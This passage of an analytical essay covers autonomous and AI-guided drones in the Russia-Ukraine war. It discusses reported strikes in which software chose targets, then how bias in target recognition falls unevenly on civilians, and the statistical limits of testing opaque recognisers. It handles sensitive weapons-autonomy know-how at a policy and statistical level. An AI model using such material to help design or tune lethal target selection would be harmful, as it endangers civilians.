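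That caution is justified, because Kokhanovskyy makes and sells drones, and a frightening story may be good for business. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he also said nobody had a connection to the drones or could see video from them, so any knowledge of what they hit must have come from another source. Two deaths from ten drones could mean that there was hardly anyone in the area, or that most of the drones failed. If the drones attacked everything they detected, it is fairly clear why they attacked a particular person. The recogniser might still be opaque, but the instruction was simple, and the user's main safeguard would have been the choice of area. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test.

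Ukraine has since tested another system that selects its own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the Times investigation appeared, told the newspaper that Ukraine had tried it against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. As of late August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. Both countries' trials targeted fuel storage, but it is unclear from Fedorov's brief description whether the sites Ukraine attacked were military or civilian.

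These tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's stated principles. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld*, an Austrian newspaper article from November 2026, describes the same commitment: AI may detect a target, but a human must order the attack. It adds that no law officially requires this. Both accounts can be true if the rule is a military policy, which a government can change or make exceptions to more easily than a law.

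### The same computer in other weapons

Before the Molniya, Russia spent months testing self-targeting on another drone, the V2U, which it has used in combat since February 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine's military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin module on a Chinese circuit board. Ukraine has also reported the module in an upgraded Shahed attack drone, the MS001, and in August 2026 in the S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. The Insider reports that the missile's module had a manufacturing date of March 2025, well after the West imposed broad export restrictions on Russia.

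A computer found in the wreckage shows what software a weapon could have run, but not necessarily what it did run. When Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson in a Shahed, UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, wrote that it "is believed to enable" target recognition and guidance in the final approach. That is much weaker evidence than finding a list of object classes. The module is a general-purpose computer, and only the software determines whether a drone uses it to navigate by landmarks, follow a vehicle an operator has marked, or select a vehicle on its own.

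An accurate hit is poor evidence of autonomy. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that Russia makes precise strikes on Kyiv with the help of mesh networks, in which drones relay radio signals to one another. Such a link lets a person keep watching through the camera of a long-range drone, so someone on the ground who sees it turn towards a particular building cannot tell whether a pilot or a program made the turn.

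### Guidance in the last seconds

In most uses of AI in this war's drones, a person still appears to choose the target. Soldiers on both sides routinely use last-mile guidance, in which the software only follows what a pilot has marked. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, titled its June assessment *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The technology has spread quickly since then. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are in use against enemy targets, and it wants every drone at the front to have such capabilities.

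Armies want autonomy because it gets more drones past jamming. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that strikes with autonomous navigation are three to four times more likely to succeed. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its add-on module, which starts at $150, raises hit rates two to five times. That claim comes from the seller, but even a doubled hit rate would be hard for an army to ignore.

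In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This figure covers AI-guided strikes, so it does not show a tenfold rise in drones that choose their own targets. The scale of the increase is also hard to judge without a starting number, since a rise from 50 hits to 500 and one from 5,000 to 50,000 are both tenfold.

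The ministry's tests, described in the same announcement, show how close last-mile guidance can come to target selection. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. A drone passed if it hit at least two times in three attempts, and six of seven manufacturers met this standard. The ministry says that a human makes the decision to use the technology. This could mean that the pilot approves each vehicle, or only that someone decides to launch the drone, in which case the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

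Passing was also a modest achievement. If a drone hits with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

which for p = 0.5 comes to 0.5. A drone that missed half the time would therefore have passed half the time. The published conditions mention one kind of target and no civilian vehicles among which the drone had to find it.

It is also unclear whether the Hornet, an American-made drone with a range of more than 200 km, has chosen its own targets. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Janes, the defence publisher for which Rozouvan writes, lists the Hornet's system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and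 engagement. If no operator approved the targets, these strikes would far outnumber every other known use of autonomous weapons against land targets in this war. But "AI targeting" may also mean that the software suggests or follows a target that an operator confirms. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the ministry's statement that AI helps such drones to "identify targets" in the final phase, which is consistent with either meaning.

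In Life.ru's *«Когда военных целей нет»*, the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov claims that Hornets choose their own targets and attack civilian vehicles when they find no military ones. He also claims that the Americans loaded images of ambulances and school buses into the drones at Ukraine's request. The article cites no wreckage, code or documents as evidence. The Ukrainian account of the Molniya also comes from a party to the war, but Ukraine let reporters photograph the hardware, and the manufacturer identified it.

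### Reports since August

Claims of further Russian use have multiplied since the Times investigation. In late September a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* presents the strike as an example of a new generation of drones, after a Ukrainian air force officer said that Russia had fitted its Geran-4 with machine vision that can recognise and track targets. This does not establish that software chose the locomotive, and the officer said that the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to assess.

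Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in late October that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia that could navigate by landmarks and carry out tasks without constant contact with an operator. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* also reports his account of a strike on a Ukrainian port, in which he said a drone launched from Crimea found a specific target by itself. If he is right, drones that seemed experimental in July were in routine use by autumn. He has a good record, having described the autonomous Molniya three days before the fatal strike, but UA.News gives no forensic findings on the port attack. Krone's survey of the field on 18 November still cited only one Russian case of an AI drone choosing its own target and killing, the strike with three civilian victims.

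In early December, Rob Lee, an analyst at the US Foreign Policy Research Institute, said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv, and that it wanted to build AI into more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027. He also said that automatic target recognition was still making a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). UNN gives no error rate. Calculating one would require knowing both what each drone was looking for and what it hit. In July, Ukrainian investigators could learn what the Molniya was looking for only because its makers had left its computer unencrypted.

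## How does bias in a targeting system lead to wrongful harm?

Bias in a targeting system is a systematic error that falls more heavily on some people, objects or places than on others. Software that mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a military one is inaccurate, but it is also biased if nearly all the lorries it gets wrong come from the same valley. Even if an army published an error rate for a drone's target recognition, that average would not show whose cars and houses are misidentified.

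The word "bias" is not always used in the same way. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, argue that its different meanings have confused the debate. They use it for any deviation from a statistical, moral or legal standard, so the same system can be biased by one standard and not by another. Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), use the word only for an unintended leaning towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) report in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* that states have not agreed on a definition either, but that those that raise the subject share a concern about unfair treatment by race, gender or class.

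### One average, two regions

Suppose a drone's software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles in region A and 5% in region B. The maker tests it on pictures of civilian vehicles, 90% of them from A, and gets an overall rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

The maker calculated its rate correctly, but the rate holds only for that mix of pictures. If the army flies the drone over 2,000 civilian vehicles in each region, it will on average wrongly flag 20 in A and 100 in B, so a driver in B is five times as likely to be flagged as a driver in A. Overall, that makes 120 out of 4,000, or 3%, more than double the rate the maker reported.

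The reported rate can improve even as the drone becomes more dangerous. Suppose an update lowers the rate in A to 0.5% but raises the rate in B to 8%. The same test now gives 0.45% + 0.8% = 1.25%, an apparent improvement. Over the same 4,000 vehicles, however, the drone would wrongly flag 170 (10 in A and 160 in B), 50 more than before the update.

If an engineer had written a rule that treated a covered roof load as a sign of a military vehicle, anyone who knew that families in region B carry water tanks on their cars might have spotted the problem in advance. A learned system has no written rule to inspect, and its log records wrong flags in the same way as right ones, so each error can look like bad luck. The bias becomes visible only when someone identifies the wrong flags, counts them by region and divides each count by the number of civilian vehicles there.

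Whoever counts the errors also has to choose the right groups. Suppose the roof load is the cause, and the software flags 9% of civilian vehicles that carry one and 1% of those that don't. Hardly any vehicles in A carry a roof load, but half of those in B do, so 5% of civilian vehicles in B are wrongly flagged. Of the 100 vehicles wrongly flagged there, 90 have a roof load. A count by region would show that civilians are at greater risk in B, but not that most of the risk falls on those with roof loads. It would also make A look safe for a family driving through with a water tank on the roof, when their vehicle would have the same 9% chance of being flagged as it would in B.

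Even the first step of this count is difficult in a war, because somebody has to establish what a burnt-out vehicle was, often on ground that the attacker does not hold. If the army simply trusts the software, it will record every vehicle struck as military, and the drone will have no recorded errors in either region. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, warn that biased outputs become data for later decisions when nobody catches them in a review after use. They are writing about software that advises human planners, but a drone maker that retrained its recogniser on past strikes would have the same problem.

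### How the skew gets in

Danks and London list five sources of bias: the training data, the information an algorithm uses, how it processes that information, its use outside the intended setting, and misreading of its output. UNIDIR's *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), to which Danks contributed, applies the list to weapons.

Bias can first enter a targeting system through its training images. Weapon developers usually work far from the battlefield and may have no access to the people and terrain the weapon will encounter. UNIDIR notes that even a slight difference in soil composition could degrade what a weapon perceives. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that learns what civilian buildings look like from Western architecture, such as churches, and applies that model everywhere. They trace such gaps to bias in society,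 and the studies they cite include Chandler's *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), also written for UNIDIR. Adding images of one region would not fill a gap in the images of another.

Then people label the pictures. Bode and Bhila point out that annotators bring their own biases to this work, often without noticing. An annotator who sees a pickup from above, with six men in the back, has to choose between "civilian" and "military", and training treats that choice as correct. If the same office labels the test pictures, the test will repeat the mistake and score the network as correct for agreeing with it. Error counts, by region or otherwise, cannot reveal a bias that the test labels share.

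UNIDIR describes software that American courts used to estimate whether prisoners would reoffend. Its users thought it predicted crimes, but it predicted arrests, and the police watch some groups more closely than others. Users of a target-recognition system trained on vehicles an army had previously attacked could make the same mistake. They might think it identified military vehicles, but it would predict which vehicles that army tends to attack, and the two are not quite the same.

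Training can make a skew worse even when every label is correct. It tries to lower the average error over all the pictures, and if 90% of them come from A, that average is

E = 0.9 × E(A) + 0.1 × E(B)

If A's pictures make up 90% of the training data and B's 10%, a change to the parameters that lowers the error on A's pictures by 0.02 and raises it on B's by 0.1 changes the average error by −0.018 + 0.010 = −0.008. Training therefore keeps the change, although B loses five times as much as A gains and nobody decided to sacrifice B. UNIDIR notes that developers pass on values when they specify what software should optimise, even though they seldom describe the choice that way. An engineer who noticed the problem could give B's pictures more weight. Danks and London would call that a processing bias too, but a useful one, because it offsets the bias in the data.

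An army can also use a system in a setting its makers did not prepare it for. UNIDIR gives the example of an autonomous weapon that works well on open terrain but behaves very differently in a crowded city. The result is the same for the drivers in region B whether the maker promised a drone for both regions but photographed only A, or sold a drone for A that the army then flew over B. Danks and London separate the two cases because the remedy for the first is better data and the remedy for the second is tighter limits on use.

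Even when a drone stays in one region, the population there can change. SIPRI reports that people with disabilities make up around 16% of a population in peacetime but can reach 30% during a conflict. Civilians also change when and where they travel. Pictures from before the war therefore no longer match the population, and the mismatch grows as the fighting goes on.

The last source of bias is the people who read the system's output. UNIDIR imagines a weapon that fires on any ship that crosses a boundary, under a commander who believes that it distinguishes friendly ships from enemy ones. The weapon sinks a friendly ship that strays over the line and ignores a hostile one just outside it, as its designers intended. The commander thinks the weapon is biased, but the error is the commander's misunderstanding of what "target" means. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output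 without enough checking, makes people less likely to notice such a misunderstanding.

### What stands in for "combatant"

Software can recognize a tank by its appearance, but it cannot directly detect whether a person is a combatant, because that is a legal status. Software that attacks people therefore has to rely on proxies, which are detectable features that tend to go with that status. A uniform is a fairly good proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, developers have to guess at others, such as age, sex, clothing, movement in a group or an object in the hands.

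Bruun and Bo show how proxies for enemy status fail. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers use them, or treat a group of armed men as a fighting unit when they are hunting or celebrating. A proxy can mislead when the statistic behind it is true. Even if most fighters in a district are young men, most young men there may not be fighters.

Leaving categories such as race or ethnicity out of the software does not solve the problem of bias. UNIDIR gives the example of a bank that removes race from its loan data but keeps applicants' addresses. If people of different races live in different streets, the address still indicates race. A drone's developers could likewise leave out ethnicity, but the system could still use headscarves, a style of tunic or the colour of a van as a proxy for it. If the system learned that proxy from data, the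 developers might never find out.

The behaviour of people under attack is even harder to interpret. At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, experts considered a hypothetical munition that would hold its fire if it detected arms raised above a head. Several objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and surrender is rare enough that data sets contain few examples of it. A badly wounded person might not be able to raise both arms. SIPRI also mentions people with sensory or intellectual impairments, because a system might classify their shouting or failure to respond as hostile.

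According to SIPRI, bias can cause harm by making software misidentify civilians as targets or fail to detect them. A system that estimates how many civilians are nearby from their phone signals will miss people too poor to own a phone, and a detector trained on images without wheelchairs may miss a person using one.

Armies used crude proxies to identify targets long before they had machine learning. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. In American "signature strikes", drone crews attacked people because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, fears that armies will write such signatures into code. Acheson, who directs the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, points to reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system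 that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to that reporting, human supervisors only checked that the target was male, which one source said took about 20 seconds. Lavender recommends targets to human planners and is not an autonomous weapon. If the reporting is accurate, though, the human check relied on another crude proxy and would have passed every civilian man the software had wrongly marked.

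Acheson adds that a skew may be deliberate, because someone could program a weapon to attack people with particular markers. SIPRI's definition excludes this case because it covers only unintended bias. The distinction should matter to investigators, since a deliberate marker might appear in a written list, as the classes did in the Molniya's code, whereas an accidental one would be somewhere among the parameters.

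### What tests of civilian cameras have found

Much of the current concern about bias goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the products were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Counting errors by gender or skin colour alone would have hidden the full gap, because darker-skinned women would have been averaged with groups that had lower error rates. A year later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that false positive rates in face recognition differed between groups by orders of magnitude. In a weapon that used face recognition to find a named person, a false positive could lead to an attack on someone else.

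These results do not carry over directly to a drone, whose camera often shows people from far away as a few dozen pixels, and which may only need to detect that they are people. Test results on that simpler task are more mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors of the kind self-driving cars need. The miss rate, the share of people a detector fails to find, was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. Children take up less of the picture, which probably explains part of the gap. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that detectors did clearly worse on children, so this result looks fairly solid.

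The eight detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* showed an average gap of only 0.44% between skin tones, which was not significant. However, three of the four general-purpose detectors had significant gaps, of between 2.17% and 3.9%, while none of the four pedestrian-specific detectors did. Poor light made the detectors' biases worse overall.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the strongest evidence against a general rule that detectors overlook darker-skinned people. It tested YOLO11, a newer general-purpose detector, on two collections of photographs labelled with people's apparent gender and either their ethnicity or their skin tone. The differences between groups were generally small, and in the collection with skin tones the detector did better on darker skin. In face detection, however, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree about gender but agree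 that detectors tend to do worse on darker-skinned people. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the detector, the pictures and the task, so nobody can infer the bias of a particular drone from the general literature.

The YOLO11 test also shows how a comparison by group can leave out the people a detector serves worst. About 10% of the photographs in one collection had no skin-tone label, so they counted towards the scores by gender but not the scores by skin tone. According to the paper, this is why the gender scores were around three points lower. For a tenth of the photographs to lower the average by three points, the detector must have scored roughly 30 points worse on them. Presumably many of the people in them were small, poorly lit or half hidden, which made them hard both to detect and to label.

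A drone may also be biased by posture, missing people more often in some positions than in others. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often eight detectors miss pedestrians, grouped by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they face and which joints are hidden. Posture matters more in war than at a road crossing because people under fire crouch, crawl and lie still.

Search-and-rescue research comes closer to a military drone's view, and its results are much worse. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested detection in colour images taken from 9 to 117 metres up, using a computer small enough to fly. For a person who kept still and wore earth tones, coverage was between 0 and 7.5%. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) degraded two sets of aerial rescue pictures to imitate floods, fires, storms and darkness. When they cut the light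 by 4.5 stops, to about a twenty-third of the original, all three detectors found nobody. In 300 real night pictures taken from drones, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The paper is a preprint by two high-school students, but the result is so extreme that modest flaws in the method would not change its meaning. A military drone might carry a thermal camera, which would help at night.

The same detection bias can protect a group from one weapon and endanger it with another. Failing to detect someone is always dangerous in a self-driving car, but in a weapon the effect depends on what the software does next. A drone that targets people will not attack those it fails to detect. But suppose a drone attacks lorries and calls off the strike if it detects a bystander. A farm worker in brown clothes, asleep in the shade of the lorry, is then in great danger because the detector has trouble with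 still people in earth tones.

Vehicle detection offers a real counterpart to regions A and B. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) trained four detectors on aerial pictures of Selwyn, in New Zealand, and tested them on pictures of Utah. Detectors trained on Utah pictures did better there by at least 25.7% on AP50, a standard score that combines missed objects with false alarms. AP50 does not measure how many civilian vehicles a weapon would wrongly flag, so it cannot replace the 1% and 5% in the example. Still, detectors trained in one peaceful place full of ordinary cars did much worse in another than detectors trained there.

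None of these studies tested a weapon, and there is very little public evidence about weapons in service. Bode and Bhila write that there is no transparency about military data sets or the assumptions in them. SIPRI's report is based on published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. This is a reasonable way to work out how a weapon could be biased and which groups to check for, but it cannot show how large the bias is in any weapon now in use. The evidence therefore does not establish whether autonomous drones already kill one ethnic group at a higher rate because of faulty recognition.

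### Unequal risk and its defenders

Many people would object to a drone whose errors fall mostly on one region, even if it kills no more people than a drone whose errors are spread evenly. Suppose regions A and B have the same number of vehicles. One drone wrongly flags 20 in A and 100 in B, and another wrongly flags 60 in each. Both wrongly flag 120, so someone who counts only total harm has no reason to prefer either. But the first drone makes drivers in B bear five times the risk, just because few of its training pictures came from their region.

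But equality cannot be all that matters. An engineer could make the first drone equal by worsening its performance in A until it flagged 100 vehicles in each region, which would help nobody. Drivers in B can fairly complain that the maker could have lowered their risk, as it did for drivers in A, but did not take the trouble. This complaint is strong if pictures of B were easy to get and weaker if the maker tried and failed, although in that case the army has a reason not to fly the drone in B.

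A second moral objection, made by critics such as Acheson, is that these weapons reduce people to data, killing someone for resembling a pattern without anyone having considered who he is. This objection would stand even if errors were equal across groups. Defenders can answer that a rifleman who fires at a uniform also responds to a pattern, and that a gunner who shells a map reference never sees anyone. That answer works well for uniforms, which soldiers wear partly to distinguish themselves from civilians, but badly for age and sex. A man can put down a rifle or take off a uniform, but he cannot stop being 25 and male, so a target profile built on such traits leaves him no way to show that he is harmless. The objection has little force against a drone that recognises only tanks, except as it applies to the crew inside.

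Defenders of these weapons rightly point out that human soldiers are biased too, as the history of the category "military-age males" shows. Bruun and Bo accept that the problem is old but argue that the speed, scale and opacity of AI are likely to amplify it. Scale seems the most important. Soldiers have different prejudices, and a prejudiced soldier does harm only where he is posted, while a thousand drones with the same software will all make the same mistake. Human and machine biases can also reinforce each other. People's assumptions enter the software through its labels, and Bode and Bhila cite research suggesting that people can pick up a machine's bias and keep it after they stop using the machine. To find out whether soldiers or the software are worse, researchers would have to show both the same scenes and compare their errors for each group of people.

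The best argument for the machine is that such a count is possible at all. An engineer can show software the same car ten thousand times, with and without a roof load, and unlike a soldier it will not tire or guess the purpose of the test. A fix can then reach every drone at once, which no training course could do for soldiers. Engineers can also count wrong flags in A and B without understanding the system's parameters. Some technical experts cited by SIPRI think it impossible to audit learned military systems sufficiently because they are black boxes, but this seems too pessimistic for measuring bias. Opacity becomes a problem later, when the engineer wants to know why B fares worse and whether the fix has removed the cause or only hidden it in the test pictures.

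The practical obstacles are larger. Measuring the rate in B requires many correctly labelled pictures of civilian life there, and SIPRI notes that collecting them means more surveillance of the people the exercise is meant to protect. Developers can correct for a mismatch between training and use if they know its size, but UNIDIR says they rarely know it in full. Raising the confidence threshold over B would make the army miss some real targets, so the army would have to be willing to accept that. Bode (2024), in *Falling under the radar*, argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one. The incentives support her argument, since the maker's customer is the army rather than the drivers in B. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, a practice that would be useful if other governments adopted it.

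A weapon is supposed to select its targets, not choose them at random, so some bias is desirable. SIPRI gives the example of an autonomous weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank, which is biased in the neutral sense of the word and works better because of it. Danks and London describe a weapon with an added module that stops it from firing near a protected historical site. The module makes the weapon's choices deviate from the statistical optimum to meet a moral standard. UNIDIR observes that arguably only a random number generator would be free of all bias.

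This is enough to reject a general complaint that a weapon is biased, but not the complaint from region B. If the drone flagged more vehicles in B because more of them were military, the difference would be no more suspicious than in UNIDIR's example of a warehouse that hires more men because the job involves lifting 40 kilograms. But the rates of 1% and 5% count only civilian vehicles, so a difference in the number of enemy vehicles cannot explain them, and the extra 80 flags serve no military purpose.

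Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and restrict them to targets that are military by nature, which excludes people, and civilian buildings that soldiers are using. These limits would eliminate most proxies for "combatant". They would help the drivers in B only if the army treated their roads as a populated area, because a drone that looks only for military lorries can still mistake a family's car for one.

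## How much can testing show about a drone nobody can explain?

Engineers cannot judge a drone's recogniser by reading it, so they have to show it many vehicles and count its mistakes. The number of trials limits what they can conclude from that count, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers fly a drone past 300 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them. Its true rate of wrongful flags, p, could still be above zero, because a drone that makes few mistakes will sometimes get through 300 vehicles by luck. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

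(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A drone that wrongly flagged one civilian vehicle in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in all 300 trials.

An army that wanted to rule out a rate above one in 10,000 would need 30,000 clean trials, and a single mistake along the way would raise the number to about 47,000. Very short trials prove very little. A drone that hit on all three attempts in the Ukrainian defence ministry's test could still miss up to 63% of the time. (The exact formula gives this figure, since 3/n is too rough for three trials.)

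The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers flew the drone past the same ten vehicles thirty times each, and its mistakes depend mainly on the vehicle, the test is closer to ten trials than 300, and the upper bound is about 26%.

The bound also fails if the maker reports only its best results. A drone with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error, so a maker that repeated the series fourteen times would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean series to show the buyer. The buyer needs to see every series, including those run before the last software fix.

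Live trials of weapons rarely reach these numbers. Thomas and Dickinson (2015), in *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach*, note that live tests of new weapons are often expensive and few, which leaves gaps in what an army knows about the weapons' performance. Simulation can fill some of these gaps, but testers then have to judge whether hundreds of simulated results match a handful of real ones.

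Combinations of conditions make the shortage worse. A recogniser may work in snow and in low sun but fail when low sun falls on snow. With five conditions (such as season, light, altitude, terrain and type of vehicle) and four settings for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 307,200 flights. Good experimental design can greatly reduce this number by spreading trials across the combinations, provided the results follow some regular pattern. According to *Informing the Warfighter*, a CHANCE article on statistics in defence testing, older test strategies typically could not measure even how two factors act together.

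### Passing the test for the wrong reason

Shortcut learning happens when a network learns a cue that gives the right answer in its training pictures but isn't what the developers meant it to learn. The sand under the tanks, from the first section, would be a shortcut. In a popular machine learning story, an army trains a network to find tanks, but it learns to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. The story is a useful illustration of the problem but not evidence that it occurred, since nobody has documented the experiment and people who retell it disagree about the details.

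An ordinary test can easily miss a shortcut that a network has learned. Developers often collect one large set of pictures, train the network on most of them and test it on the rest. If nearly all the tanks in the collection stand on sand, nearly all the tanks in the test will too, and a network that detects sand instead of tanks will pass. Testing on more pictures from the same collection would narrow the statistical bound without revealing the mistake.

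A detector's score can depend heavily on the choice of test pictures. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a detector of surface landmines, intended to help clear them, scored 99.3% on a test set only partly separate from its training material and 71.5% on a completely separate one. The second set may simply have been harder, so the drop does not prove that the detector had learned a shortcut. But a buyer who saw only the first figure would have badly misjudged the detector.

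Testers can look for shortcuts by changing one thing at a time. They can photograph the same tank on sand, grass and tarmac, and then photograph the sand without the tank. If the score depends on the sand rather than the tank, they have found the fault without reading the network's parameters. But they have to suspect the sand first, and a network may rely on something no one would think to vary, such as a faint pattern left by one camera.

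### Aerial detectors in new conditions

Even a network with no obvious shortcut tends to do worse after a distribution shift. Lekhak and colleagues tested 35 detector versions from nine families on 33,771 pictures of replica mines, taken from low-flying drones and ground vehicles. They trained the detectors on pictures of grass and gravel in Italy, then tested them on other Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States, where the slopes, viewing distances and some of the mines' colours also differed.

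The best detector in Italy had an AP50 detection score of 0.908. A different detector did best in the United States, scoring 0.799 and finding only about two thirds of the mines. A buyer who relied on the Italian test would therefore have missed the detector that worked best abroad. Testing only in familiar conditions can lead buyers to choose the wrong system, as well as inflate its score.

In the same study, much of the apparent failure abroad came from faulty test labels rather than from the detector. The original labels omitted some mines, had boxes in the wrong place and, in the American pictures, had the codes for the two types of mine swapped. Correcting the codes alone raised one detector family's average American score by about 25 percentage points, and better labels raised its Italian scores by 14.6 to 19.6 points. An army has the same problem if its labels are poor. *Exploring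 Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) cites a US survey in which only 13% of active-duty personnel said their defence agency had the systems to label data effectively.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, studied an easier task, in which a network sorts whole aerial pictures by the kind of scene they show. They trained three networks on one collection and tested them on two others, using only scene types that the collections had in common. The best network fell from 98.8% correct on familiar pictures to 91.5% on the harder of the two new collections. The smallest fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, so its share of wrong answers rose from about one in 55 to one in six, although nobody had tried to deceive it.

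Better design helps, but detectors still do poorly on small objects in unfamiliar conditions. *LiG-DETR* (2026) reports tests of a detector on drone pictures in weather and light it had not trained on, including fog, rain and night. Its average precision was 29.1%, five points higher than a strong rival's. On small objects, which are what a drone sees from high up, the score was 16.5%. Average precision is a demanding measure, so 29.1% does not mean that only 29.1% of the boxes were right. Tsourveloudis likewise found that detectors which did fairly well on clean aerial pictures with a few large objects got worse on crowded scenes where many objects were less than 20 pixels across.

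Some reported drops in accuracy reflect both a change of scene and a harder task. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one standard detector scored 50% lower, and a second 30% lower, on a collection of aerial pictures than on ground-level photographs. People look smaller from the air, so they would be harder to detect even for a detector trained on aerial pictures. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) states more generally that existing test collections cannot systematically show why detectors fail. A picture from another country differs in its buildings, soil, light and often camera, all at once. Testers can measure the fall in accuracy, but they cannot tell from it whether accuracy would be higher or lower in a third country.

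### Known unknowns

UNIDIR (2023) calls a system's inability to adapt to new conditions "brittleness", and blames it when systems that seem highly capable in testing fail dramatically in use. An earlier UNIDIR report, Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* (2021), argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. War makes all four conditions hard to meet. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list the common faults as missing data, poor-quality data, false data and a mismatch between development and use.

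A drone can meet all of these faults in a single flight. Smoke hides half of a lorry, dust on the lens blurs the other half, a faulty sensor reports the wrong altitude, and the lorry is a make that is missing from the training images. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a milder case from October 2020. In a sales demonstration, using footage the company had presumably chosen, an executive of a military sensor company showed software that he said could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

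Holland Michel concludes that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is true of particular failures, but a user may still be able to predict how often they will happen. An insurer cannot say who will crash a car next year, but can forecast the number of crashes quite well because next year's roads will be much like this year's. Similarly, a commander could use the failure rate from a drone's trials to forecast the number of failures in a war, if conditions stayed like those in the trials. A known unknown becomes much more dangerous when changing conditions alter that rate, because the commander then knows neither which vehicles the drone will misidentify nor how many.

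Mary Cummings, an American engineer, expects AI weapons to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) includes among these problems latent failure modes, which are faults that stay hidden until particular conditions trigger them. She recommends rigorous testing and governance rather than bans in the paper, which the US Navy's research office partly funded. Testing works well for finding common faults but is less likely to reveal latent ones. If a fault appears in only one flight in 5,000, testers have about a 6% chance of seeing it in 300 flights. Cummings also warns that generative AI can behave differently from one run to the next, so testers of a drone that takes instructions in words may have to repeat every scenario many times.

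### Testing in an artificial world

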